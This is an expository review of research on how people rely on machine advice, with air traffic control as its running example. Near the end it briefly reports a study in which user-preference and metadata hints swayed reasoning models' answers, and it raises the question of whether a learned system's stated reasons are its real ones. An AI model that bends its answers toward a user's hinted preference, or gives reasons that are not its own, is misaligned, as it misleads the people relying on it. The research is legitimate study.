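In the third experiment, all three advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants about 58% of the time. When the participant's first answer was right, the first adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if the participant was unsure. The second did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time regardless of confidence. The 23 participants who received no feedback gave the first adviser the highest ratings, although its lead over the second was not statistically significant. The 25 participants who received feedback trusted the first adviser least.

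These were small groups judging dots, and the advisers' patterns were artificial. However, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found a similar effect with machine advice. When participants knew nothing about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on the decisions they were confident about. Information about the model's overall performance changed the effect.

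The heuristic is most misleading when the user is confidently wrong. Suppose a controller habitually underestimates how quickly a certain type of aircraft climbs, and feels sure of her estimates. Her opinion of an aid with the same flaw will rise each time it repeats her mistake, while she will count the corrections from an aid without the flaw as errors. This is the mistake in Elga's story of the horse races, and the experiments suggest that people make a version of it.

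### Aids that make human mistakes

In Pescetelli and Yeung's second and third experiments, how often an adviser agreed with a participant depended on the participant's answer. Real aids usually have fixed strengths and weaknesses, which may or may not resemble those of their users. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) compared equally accurate aids that made mistakes on different questions.

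The researchers first asked 305 people to answer 50 questions in one of three tasks: judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or predicting whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. This showed which questions people found hard. They then built aids by changing some of the correct answers. Human-like aids were wrong on the questions that most people got wrong, "anti-human-like" aids were wrong on those that most people got right, and a third group were wrong at random. Some aids were as accurate as a majority vote of the first participants, and others were right 84% of the time.

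Another 596 people each worked with one aid. They answered a question, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. For the first 25 questions they learned whether they and the aid had been right, and for the next 25 they did not.

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Anti-human-like errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant first disagreed with the aid | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Participant switched, given disagreement | 43% | 31% | 26% |
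| Overall rise in agreement after advice | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |

Participants were much more willing to accept opposing advice from an aid that made human-like errors, but that aid opposed them less than half as often as the anti-human-like aid. The anti-human-like aid therefore changed more of their answers in total. A designer who measured only how often people accept opposing advice would favour the human-like aid, even though it changed fewer decisions.

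Participants also rated the human-like aids as more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate than the anti-human-like ones, although the researchers had made them equally accurate. Feedback in the first half of the experiment did not prevent this.

People's greater willingness to follow human-like aids is not necessarily a bias. When an aid's errors overlap with the user's, the aid is right in a larger share of their disagreements, as the previous section's calculation showed, so switching more often can be the better policy. The results by type of advice only partly fit this explanation. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' regression implies that participants accepted correct opposing advice about 47% of the time from human-like aids and 36% from anti-human-like ones. For incorrect opposing advice, the figures were about 34% and 12%.

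Participants were much better at resisting bad advice from the anti-human-like aids than from the human-like ones, probably because the anti-human-like aids made their mistakes on easy questions, where participants had good reason to be confident. Human-like aids make their mistakes on questions that people find hard, so a user who has the right answer may not be confident enough to keep it.

Participants' final answers were slightly more accurate with the anti-human-like aids, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. These aids' errors complemented the participants' own, which gave participants more chances to improve. But compared with participants using other aids, they ended up with the right answer on a smaller share of the questions that either they or the aid had answered correctly.

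The aids were deliberately extreme, since a working aid would seldom be wrong exactly where people are right, and the participants were members of the public. The experiment also varied only the pattern of errors, and participants received no information about the aids' methods, so the result is more direct evidence about error correlation than about strategic conformance.

### How radiologists combine their reading with a prediction

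In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists on a task closer to their ordinary work. The radiologists judged from chest X-rays how likely various abnormalities were. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the system did not use.

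The clinical history improved the radiologists' judgements, but on average the system's predictions did not, even though the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved judgements in some cases and made them worse in others. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' revisions with those of an ideal reasoner and found that the radiologists gave the system's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two sources as more independent than they were.

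The second error, neglecting overlap in the evidence, can make people too confident when a system agrees with them. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an abnormality before anyone looks at an X-ray. A radiologist examines it and puts the chance at 70%, and so does the system. If their evidence is independent, she should multiply the odds, and 7/3 × 7/3 gives about 5.4, or a probability of 84%. But if both are responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, the system's prediction adds no information and she should stay at 70%.

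Underweighting makes her move too little towards a prediction that contains new information, while neglecting the correlation makes her count old information twice, so the two errors do not simply cancel out. Telling her to trust the system more in general would reduce the first error but could worsen the second. The same applies to a controller whose aid uses radar data she has already seen.

### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

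In these studies, the adviser's errors and evidence affected how people weighed the advice. Early findings conflicted on whether people discount advice merely because it comes from a machine.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues summarise the result as people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

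These findings are compatible because the first concerns people who have seen an algorithm fail and the second mostly concerns people who have not. Someone may trust an algorithm at first and quickly lose that trust after seeing it fail. Logg and colleagues also found that professional experts gave less weight to algorithmic advice than ordinary participants did, which made the experts less accurate. Results from online volunteers may therefore not apply to air traffic controllers.

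Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and concluded that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human at the task and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. If either condition was not met, they tended to prefer a human. This suggests that it is not very useful to ask whether people are averse to algorithms in general. For example, a controller might consider an aid highly capable at calculating closing speeds and still think that her own sector needs judgement it lacks.

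Grgić-Hlača and colleagues raise another possibility, that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a reaction to the kind of mistakes they make. An algorithm that fails on a question everyone finds easy looks more foolish than a person who fails on a hard one. If so, an aid that made more human-like mistakes could provoke less aversion, but it would correct fewer of its users' errors.

People's willingness to consult an automated advisor is also a poor guide to their willingness to let it act for them. When Park and colleagues asked participants which of three chatbot advisors they would use for new tasks, participants chose none of them 12% of the time for consultation and 38% of the time when the advisor would act on their behalf. The study had no human advisors for comparison, so it does not show whether participants would have delegated more readily to a person.

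### Measuring appropriate reliance

The weight of advice shows how far people move, but not whether they were right to do so. For questions with a correct answer, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a measure with two parts, both based on cases where the user's first answer differs from the aid's:

- relative AI reliance = correct switches / cases where only the aid was right
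- relative self-reliance = correct refusals / cases where only the user was right

Some researchers leave out cases where the user and the aid give the same answer, because an observer cannot tell whether a user who keeps that answer is relying on the aid or on herself. If she abandons it, they regard the result as collaboration rather than reliance.

Suppose the controller and the aid make 100 decisions. The aid alone is right in 25 of them, and she switches to its answer in 15. She alone is right in 10, and she keeps her answer in 7. Her relative AI reliance is 15/25 = 0.60 and her relative self-reliance is 7/10 = 0.70.

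Her total of 1.3 is higher than the 1 expected from random switching, which shows that she can tell good advice from bad to some extent. The expected total is 1 however often she switches at random. For example, if she had switched at random in 60% of disagreements, her expected scores would have been 0.60 and 0.40.

Yet she would have done better to follow the aid every time. Suppose both were right in another 60 decisions and both wrong in the remaining 5, and that she keeps any answer they share. She would be right 70 times without the aid and 82 times with it (60 + 15 + 7), but the aid alone would be right 85 times. She can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but she rejects it too readily. She refused the aid's advice in 17 disagreements where one of them was right, and the aid was right in 10 of those.

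The two ratios therefore need to be read alongside the number of cases behind each. If the numbers were reversed, with her alone right in 25 cases and the aid alone in 10, the same ratios would reduce her correct answers from 85 to an average of 83.5, so she would do slightly better to ignore the aid. Schemmer and colleagues add that if the aid's errors are random, with no pattern the user could detect, she should follow whichever is more accurate, her own judgment or the aid.

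Not all experimenters use this measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and classed ten under the approach that includes Schemmer and colleagues' measure and ten under a more traditional one, so figures for appropriate reliance may not be comparable. For instance, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode incorrect AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without explanations. That would equal a relative self-reliance of 0.40 only if the participants had started with the right answer in every such case.

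### Confidence and advice from generative AI

Most of the experiments so far used aids that gave a number or chose between two answers. Generative AI systems give written advice, which users can adopt in part and often cannot score as right or wrong. These users may therefore have to rely even more on their own confidence.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's self-reported reliance on a language model and their tendency to follow its recommendations. Self-reported reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

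In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) examined how confidence affects the use of advice and how advice then affects confidence. In their first study, 200 people in the United States wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before and after writing each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI system. They could request advice, which the researchers had generated beforehand with a version of GPT-4, so everyone who asked saw the same text.

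People who requested advice had started out more confident in the system and less confident in themselves, much like Lee and Moray's plant operators when they chose automatic control. Afterwards, those who had taken advice became more confident in the system, while those who had declined it became more confident in themselves, and both groups were more satisfied with the choice they had made.

That pattern could arise because people who choose to ask for advice differ from those who don't. In the second study, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised participants' confidence in both the system and themselves, so the advice itself had an effect.

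The extra confidence did not reliably indicate a better plan. The researchers had removed a key step from each piece of advice. Participants who obtained or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, probably because the advice was long, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. A detailed answer may have made the task feel complete.

The study used a model from early 2024, and participants could not write their own requests or ask follow-up questions, so the results may not fully apply to current systems. It also measured reliance as the similarity between each participant's plan and the advice. Without a first plan from each person, that measure cannot show how much participants took from the system and how much they would have written anyway.

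## What explanations do for unfamiliar advice

If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, as Yaniv suggested, showing them the reasons should make them more willing to accept it. Air traffic researchers have taken a particular interest in this idea because an optimising aid is only useful if it sometimes recommends a manoeuvre the controller would not have chosen, and controllers are most likely to reject those recommendations.

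*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* uses a grid to classify aids by whether they match the controller's methods and whether they show their reasoning. An aid that does neither is "stupid AI", because it does strange things for no apparent reason. One that only shows its reasoning is "peculiar AI", which still does strange things, but the controller understands why. The grid also labels advice that matches the controller's methods "the right thing", treating her own method as the correct standard. It still suggests a testable hypothesis, that advice to slow A should become more acceptable once the controller can see why the aid recommends it.

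### The MAHALO trials

The European research project MAHALO tested this hypothesis in simulations with working controllers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results for 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after leaving out two whose data contained errors. The group in Italy averaged 21 years of experience and the group in Sweden about 17, far more than the controllers at Shannon.

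Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice, facing each of six scenarios six times. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The researchers reused two of the six scenarios, one with aircraft converging at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. Each controller saw each scenario nine times, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency.

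#### How the researchers produced the advice

*Personal advice* was meant to match the individual controller. The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, but there were too few solutions and the networks performed poorly. Instead, they looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and built a personal model from those. The personal advice therefore came from what Linköping University describes as conventional data analysis rather than from a learned system.

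*Group advice* came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions recorded in Italy, and the Swedish version from 1,296 recorded in both countries.

*Optimised advice* ignored controllers' preferences. It came from a program that learned by trial and error how to adjust an existing conflict-avoidance algorithm to keep aircraft safely apart and close to their planned routes. The researchers gave the program different options in the two countries, and its advice differed greatly. In Italy, 20 seconds into the scenario, it recommended a turn of about 15 degrees and aimed for the aircraft to pass 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it gave its advice after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles.

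At the lowest level of transparency, the display showed only a line for the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The highest level also included a short text about the solution, which gave the planned distance between the aircraft as they passed.

Controllers could accept the advice as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft. The Italian results therefore show how much controllers altered the advice, but not how often they would have rejected it.

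#### Results by site and scenario

| Site and conflict | Agreement ratings | What controllers usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised advice higher than personal and group | Accepted optimised advice as given, nudged the other two |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised advice higher than group | Accepted personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, often nudged or reversed group advice |
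| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group advice higher than optimised | Accepted personal and group advice as given, often nudged or reversed optimised advice |

Controllers therefore liked optimised advice best in one Italian scenario and least in one Swedish scenario. Their changes to the advice followed the same pattern. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they changed the intended separation by an average of 0.54 miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 miles when it was personal. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, they changed it significantly more when the advice was optimised.

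The most likely reason is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. An early, slight turn requires little work from the controller. The Swedish version came later and left more space between aircraft than many controllers wanted, and in the 134-degree conflict they tended to reduce that space. Whether controllers accept optimised advice seems to depend on what the designers optimised and which options they allowed, so neither result applies to optimised advice in general.

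In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice was, and the difference was significant at the lowest level of transparency. Westin and colleagues point out that each personal model rested on only six solutions to the conflict, and that most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way, or how much room they left. The model may therefore not match what the controller would do next. At Shannon, by contrast, the conformal advice was a solution that the controller had once chosen. Because the personal advice in the Italian study may not have matched the controllers' own approach, the result is weak evidence against matching advice to the user.

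#### What the extra detail did

Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. Westin and colleagues had expected controllers to respond better to more transparent advice, but the trend was slightly in the opposite direction. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, more detail raised agreement with group advice and lowered it for personal and optimised advice.

To find out why, the researchers looked at how much separation each controller usually left between aircraft when working without advice. They then split the controllers at each site by whether that separation was closer to or farther from the distance the optimised advice aimed for. With more detail, the closer group generally responded to the optimised advice as well as before or better, while the farther group tended to alter it more and agree with it less. In the Italian 134-degree conflict at the highest level of detail,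 the median change to the intended separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the farther group.

A user who understands advice better may reasonably accept less of it. Suppose a controller usually leaves 7 miles between aircraft. If the display shows only a line turning aircraft B to the right, she may accept the turn. If it also shows that the aid's target is 10.5 miles, she learns that B will fly farther than she thinks necessary, and she reduces the turn.

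CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, concludes from this that, in general, transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice. A designer should therefore not expect it to raise acceptance of all advice. The argument is sound, but CORDIS presents it as a thought experiment, and the trials did not test it. A controller who dislikes a separation of 10.5 miles would leave a different amount of room, but that does not make the aid's advice an error. Westin and colleagues accept that what counts as optimal depends partly on the user.

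The text also gave the controller more information about the aid's target than about the reasons for it. She might have accepted a wider gap if she had known that it allowed for an uncertain wind forecast. With only the distance, she could do little except compare it with the gap she usually left.

#### How far to trust the pattern

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The groups had nine members each in Italy and seven each in Sweden, and the researchers decided to split the controllers into groups only after noticing that their usual separations clustered around two values. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the dividing line fell between controllers who were 1.0 and 1.1 miles from the aid's target.

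The researchers could also compare the two groups in 84 ways, across seven measures, three levels of transparency and four combinations of site and scenario. About four of these comparisons would be significant by chance if the groups did not differ. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, and the closer group responded more favourably in ten of them. That is probably more than chance, although the same people contributed to many of the comparisons. However, six of the 11 differences appeared at the highest level of transparency and four at the lowest. The trials therefore give evidence that controllers prefer advice close to their usual separation, but weaker evidence that extra detail strengthens this preference.

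*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless recommends that an aid give its reasons when its solution differs from what the controller prefers. This is sensible but goes beyond what MAHALO found. The paper also draws on ARTIMATION, a related project in which 11 controllers and 10 students saw solutions with no explanation, with a heat map of possible solutions, or with a data-driven story about the chosen one. The controllers were less optimistic than the students that such displays would improve performance, and thought explanations more useful for planning than for urgent decisions. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that in an urgent conflict a controller may want any workable solution and need to know only how far apart the aircraft will pass.

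### Shared reasons for an opposite answer

In the MAHALO trials, the extra detail could show a controller that the aid's goal differed from hers. Opposing advice might be more welcome if the advisor argued from what the user already cares about. In Park and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, the advisor that participants chose most often, in 40% of cases, argued this way.

In one dilemma, participants had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisor that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision recommended staying at home. It argued that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Across the eight dilemmas, this advisor was 8.3 percentage points ahead of the one that shared both the participant's reasons and decision (p = .006).

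The study does not quite show that shared reasons make a different answer acceptable. When two advisors both recommended the option that a participant's values favoured, participants chose the one that also shared their reasons only about 2 points more often, which could easily be chance. Participants may simply have wanted to hear the case for the other option. Testing this would have required a fourth advisor that recommended the opposite option for reasons the participant did not share. The researchers wrote such replies for every dilemma, but showed each participant only the other three kinds.

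The preference also weakened for new tasks, where the balance moved 12.9 points towards the advisor that shared both its reasons and its decision. Participants refused every advisor in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting a message and 38% about acting. Those with the most one-sided values refused a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the most balanced values.

Greater autonomy may not fully explain the change in preference, because participants also could no longer see the advisors' replies before choosing. The comparison between consulting and acting is less confounded because both questions used the same six tasks. All the choices were hypothetical.

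The study measures which advisor people prefer, and not whether they decide better with its help. This limits what it can tell a designer of aids for factual decisions. An aid that minimises fuel burn could describe its advice in terms of monitoring because the controller cares about monitoring, and she might then accept it more often. But the description would not help her judge whether slowing A would work, and it would hide the goal that actually produced the recommendation. (Whether a learned system's stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

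### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations improve decisions about differing advice if they are more convincing when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the aid is right in 71% of its disagreements with the controller. If its explanations convince her 80% of the time whether or not the advice is right, the chance that the aid is right remains 71% even when she is convinced. If they convince her 80% of the time when the aid is right but only 40% of the time when it is wrong, the chance rises to 83% when she is convinced and falls to 45% when she is not. She should then keep her own answer whenever the explanation fails to convince her.

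Recent experiments suggest that ordinary written explanations often do little to help people judge whether advice is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they overrode incorrect advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

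A general rise in acceptance can still help when users reject too much of an accurate aid's advice, because almost anything that makes them accept more of it will improve their decisions on average. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the explanation reduces reliance loss but leaves discrimination loss largely unchanged. A designer could get the same benefit by telling users how accurate the aid is. With a less accurate aid, the same explanation could do harm.

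Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told participants that the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so many would probably have done better to copy its answers.

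Participants who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting one. Each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 42%. For example, one more point would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that participants welcomed explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. Perceived explainability and trust were strongly correlated (r = .71). The paper suggests that participants treated the explanations as reassurance and did not evaluate them as evidence. If so, asking users whether they find explanations helpful is a poor test of whether the explanations help them catch mistakes.

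#### Evidence the user can inspect

Explanations may work better when they lead the user to something she can check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connected a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the analysis behind them. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either computer code or no explanation. Designers should prefer results like these to a general rise in acceptance. However, the experiments measured ratings of single claims, and a user might judge a claim's accuracy better without making a better decision.

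In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared evidence and explanations directly. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Each person saw eight claims, each with the system's verdict and level of certainty, and could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

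Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source, whether or not the system was right and whether or not they had an explanation. Those who had explanations used the documents less, but still consulted them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A written explanation can therefore replace some of the checking it ought to encourage. That does little harm when the explanation's flaws are easy to see, but a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may give the reader no reason to open the documents.

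People who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a similar but small correlation between self-reported reliance and use of explanations (r = .26), possibly from the same participants. It is unclear whether explanations build trust or people who already trust a system are content with what it tells them.

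Warren and colleagues gave participants up to five minutes for each claim. They added the limit after early tests without one, in which people often read the documents and ignored the system's verdict and explanation, since they could answer the question themselves. In general, evidence works as an explanation only if the user can check it faster than she can solve the problem. If she has time to examine all of it, she may not need the aid, and if she has 15 seconds, as the controllers at Shannon did, she cannot examine much.

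Displaying a source may also reassure people who never open it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources, yet opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, but a list of poor ones might have looked just as reassuring.

### Explanations that address the user's own choice

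A controller who would turn B behind A mainly wants to know why slowing A is better than turning B. Most explanations give only the reasons for the recommendation, so she has to work out the comparison herself. Westin and colleagues end their report on MAHALO by proposing that future aids explain why a recommended solution is better than the one the operator prefers.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of explanation with 628 members of the public. Participants read about fictional people and chose the best of seven forms of exercise for each. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. An ordinary explanation listed the ways pilates suited her. In a contrastive explanation, participants read that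 many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle but would do less for her flexibility.

To write such an explanation, the system has to predict what the user would choose. Buçinca and colleagues trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's choices. Software then found where the two recommendations differed, and a language model described the differences in a few sentences. Participants made five choices alone, 14 with the aid and five more alone. The aid was right in ten of the 14.

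| | Correct with the aid | Followed the aid when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with participant's actual choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Participants who saw the predicted contrast did better on the final questions than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = .02), so they seem to have learned more about the task. But their decisions while using the aid were no more accurate, and they followed its wrong advice just as often.

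The design of the experiment may partly explain why over-reliance did not fall. When the aid was wrong, it recommended the mistake people were most likely to make, and the explanation compared this with another wrong answer. A participant who picked the better of the two would still have been wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive explanations might reduce over-reliance if the alternative were sometimes better than the advice. For a controller, the alternative often would be better, since it is her own solution and she may be right.

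The over-reliance figure also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, because the aid's wrong answers were ones people often chose. The aid still misled some participants. On the questions where it was wrong, 14% of participants using it chose correctly, compared with 29% of those working alone.

A system can also ask for the user's choice instead of predicting it. Participants who chose first and then read why the aid's answer was better felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the predicted contrast from the start. They followed wrong advice just as often, although earlier studies had found that deciding first makes people less likely to accept it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed directly at a participant's own answer was more persuasive, which cancelled the benefit of deciding first.

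Predicting the user's choice avoids this problem, but the prediction can be wrong. Participants learned somewhat less when the explanation compared the advice with a randomly chosen exercise (41% correct afterwards), though the difference from the predicted contrast was only marginally significant (p = .09). The personal models in MAHALO suggest that accurate predictions for an individual controller may be hard to get. If an aid explains why slowing A is better than climbing B when the controller was considering turning B, the explanation doesn't tell her why slowing A is better than turning B.

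### What an explanation must let the user check

The experiments support using explanations that would look different if the advice were wrong. "Slowing A is the most efficient solution" is not such an explanation, because the aid could display the same sentence if it had an outdated speed for A. If the explanation instead shows the speed the aid used, the controller may notice the error by comparing that speed with the radar.

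A controller also needs to know the aid's goal. In MAHALO, controllers could see from the intended separation where the advice departed from their own preferences, and some of them changed it. If the aid also gave the reason for that distance, a controller could tell whether the advice reflected information she lacked or only a different preference. Only new information would give her a reason to reconsider her view of the facts.

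A comparison with the controller's own plan has to allow for her plan being better. Buçinca and colleagues' explanations mentioned any advantage of the alternative, but always concluded in favour of the aid. A display that showed where both aircraft would be each minute under either plan would let the controller judge for herself. If turning B would bring it close to a third aircraft that she had overlooked, she could see why her plan fails. If slowing A would leave too little room, she could see that too, and reject the advice. She might also see that both plans fail, which a two-way comparison can easily hide.

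None of these experiments tested such a display with controllers, who would have to read it in the few seconds available. The display would also show only the aid's predictions. If both sets of predicted positions were based on the same wrong wind forecast, an unsafe manoeuvre would look safe, and the controller would need a separate source of wind data to discover the mistake.

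## Why a track record and an explanation say less about learned systems

A display that compares two manoeuvres can help the controller only if it reflects what the aid really calculated. With a conventional aid, an engineer can check this. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, describe an algorithm that plans routes for aircraft crossing a sector. It searches a grid of possible turning points, rules out any leg that would cause a conflict or need too sharp a turn, and looks for the route with the least delay. If it sends aircraft B on an odd-looking detour, an engineer can find out which conflict ruled out the straighter route. (The researchers designed the algorithm so that controllers could interpret it, but did not test whether they can.)

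Performance, process and purpose support one another well for an aid like this because it does one job, has a written method, and stays the same until somebody changes it. A good record is evidence that the method is sound, and the method shows which other conflicts the record is likely to apply to.

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or feedback, so nobody wrote the rules it follows. Most of the research on what users can infer about such systems concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text. People use the same model to write code and to summarise a doctor's notes, so its task has no clear boundary. Zou and colleagues think learned methods are still far from ready for controllers to use with live traffic. The evidence below therefore applies to a controller's aid only by analogy.

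### Uneven competence

When a colleague solves a difficult conflict, a controller can reasonably expect him to solve an easy one, because people usually learn the easy cases first. A learned system's abilities may not build on one another this way, so its success on a difficult conflict is weaker evidence that it will solve an easy one.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answers. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

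For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the system's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. When people did generalise, they reasoned much as they would about a person. A correct answer about a television sitcom did not affect what they expected in arithmetic, and a mistake on an easy question made them doubt the system on a hard one. They were also more likely to revise their estimates after a mistake. A statistical model trained on their responses put the chance at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

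These habits led people to misjudge Llama-2 (70B), one of the models tested. Respondents who saw it calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. It answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but failed to identify the clearly wrong act when one person stabbed somebody and another took away a child's games. It kept track of three football players as they swapped positions in one puzzle, but lost track of them in an almost identical one. The football case is the most troubling for a user because hardly anyone would see the two puzzles as different tasks.

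Uneven competence can make a more capable aid less useful. Suppose a sector produces 60 conflicts between pairs of level aircraft, 20 that involve three aircraft, and 20 simple ones in which one aircraft is climbing. Aid X solves only the 60 level pairs. Aid Y solves those and the 20 with three aircraft, but fails on the climbs. A controller who sees X fail with three aircraft uses it only for level pairs and solves the other 40 conflicts herself, getting 36 right, for a total of 96 good solutions. If she sees Y handle three aircraft, she may assume it can also handle a simple climb and follow it everywhere, for a total of 80. She does worse with Y, although it solves every conflict that X solves and 20 more. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models related in this way, as long as neither is always right or always wrong.

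They also looked for the effect in eight real models by comparing what people would expect of each model with how it answered. When misplaced trust and misplaced doubt counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). They then weighted the scores for a cautious user, who relies on a model only if she is at least 99% sure of it. GPT-4 now had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca the best (0.392).

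That reversal is weak evidence that larger models mislead people more. The gap is only 1.3 points, the scores rest on 500 pairs of questions, and the expectations came from the statistical model rather than directly from people. The level of the scores is more informative. With that weighting, they depend almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong, and they imply that people would have given those wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right, whichever model they came from. However, respondents saw only one answer before revising, and someone who has used a system for months has much more evidence. The models are also old, and newer ones may well pass the questions that Llama-2 failed, but their remaining mistakes may not be where users expect them.

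To learn from a record, the user must also know which answers were right. A controller can often find out whether a manoeuvre worked, but people consult general-purpose models about subjects they know little about. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers wrote 30 hard two-choice questions and tested them on people working alone, who were right 47% of the time, with an average confidence of 64.3%. If these participants had marked a perfect model against their own answers, they would have put its accuracy at 47%.

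### A record belongs to a setting and a version

People use a language model through other software, which adds instructions, supplies documents and controls what appears on the screen. The same model can give different answers when the instructions or documents change.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. One kind suggested that the user favoured a particular answer, and another appeared in metadata. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that contained one.

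A control centre's software might attach a colleague's note to each conflict, or a list of the manoeuvres that controllers had recently chosen, and either could act as a hint to the model. If the controller built her trust before the centre added the notes, her record of the model's performance comes from a setting that no longer exists, although the screen may look the same. If the advice came from a written algorithm, she could ask an engineer whether it reads the notes.

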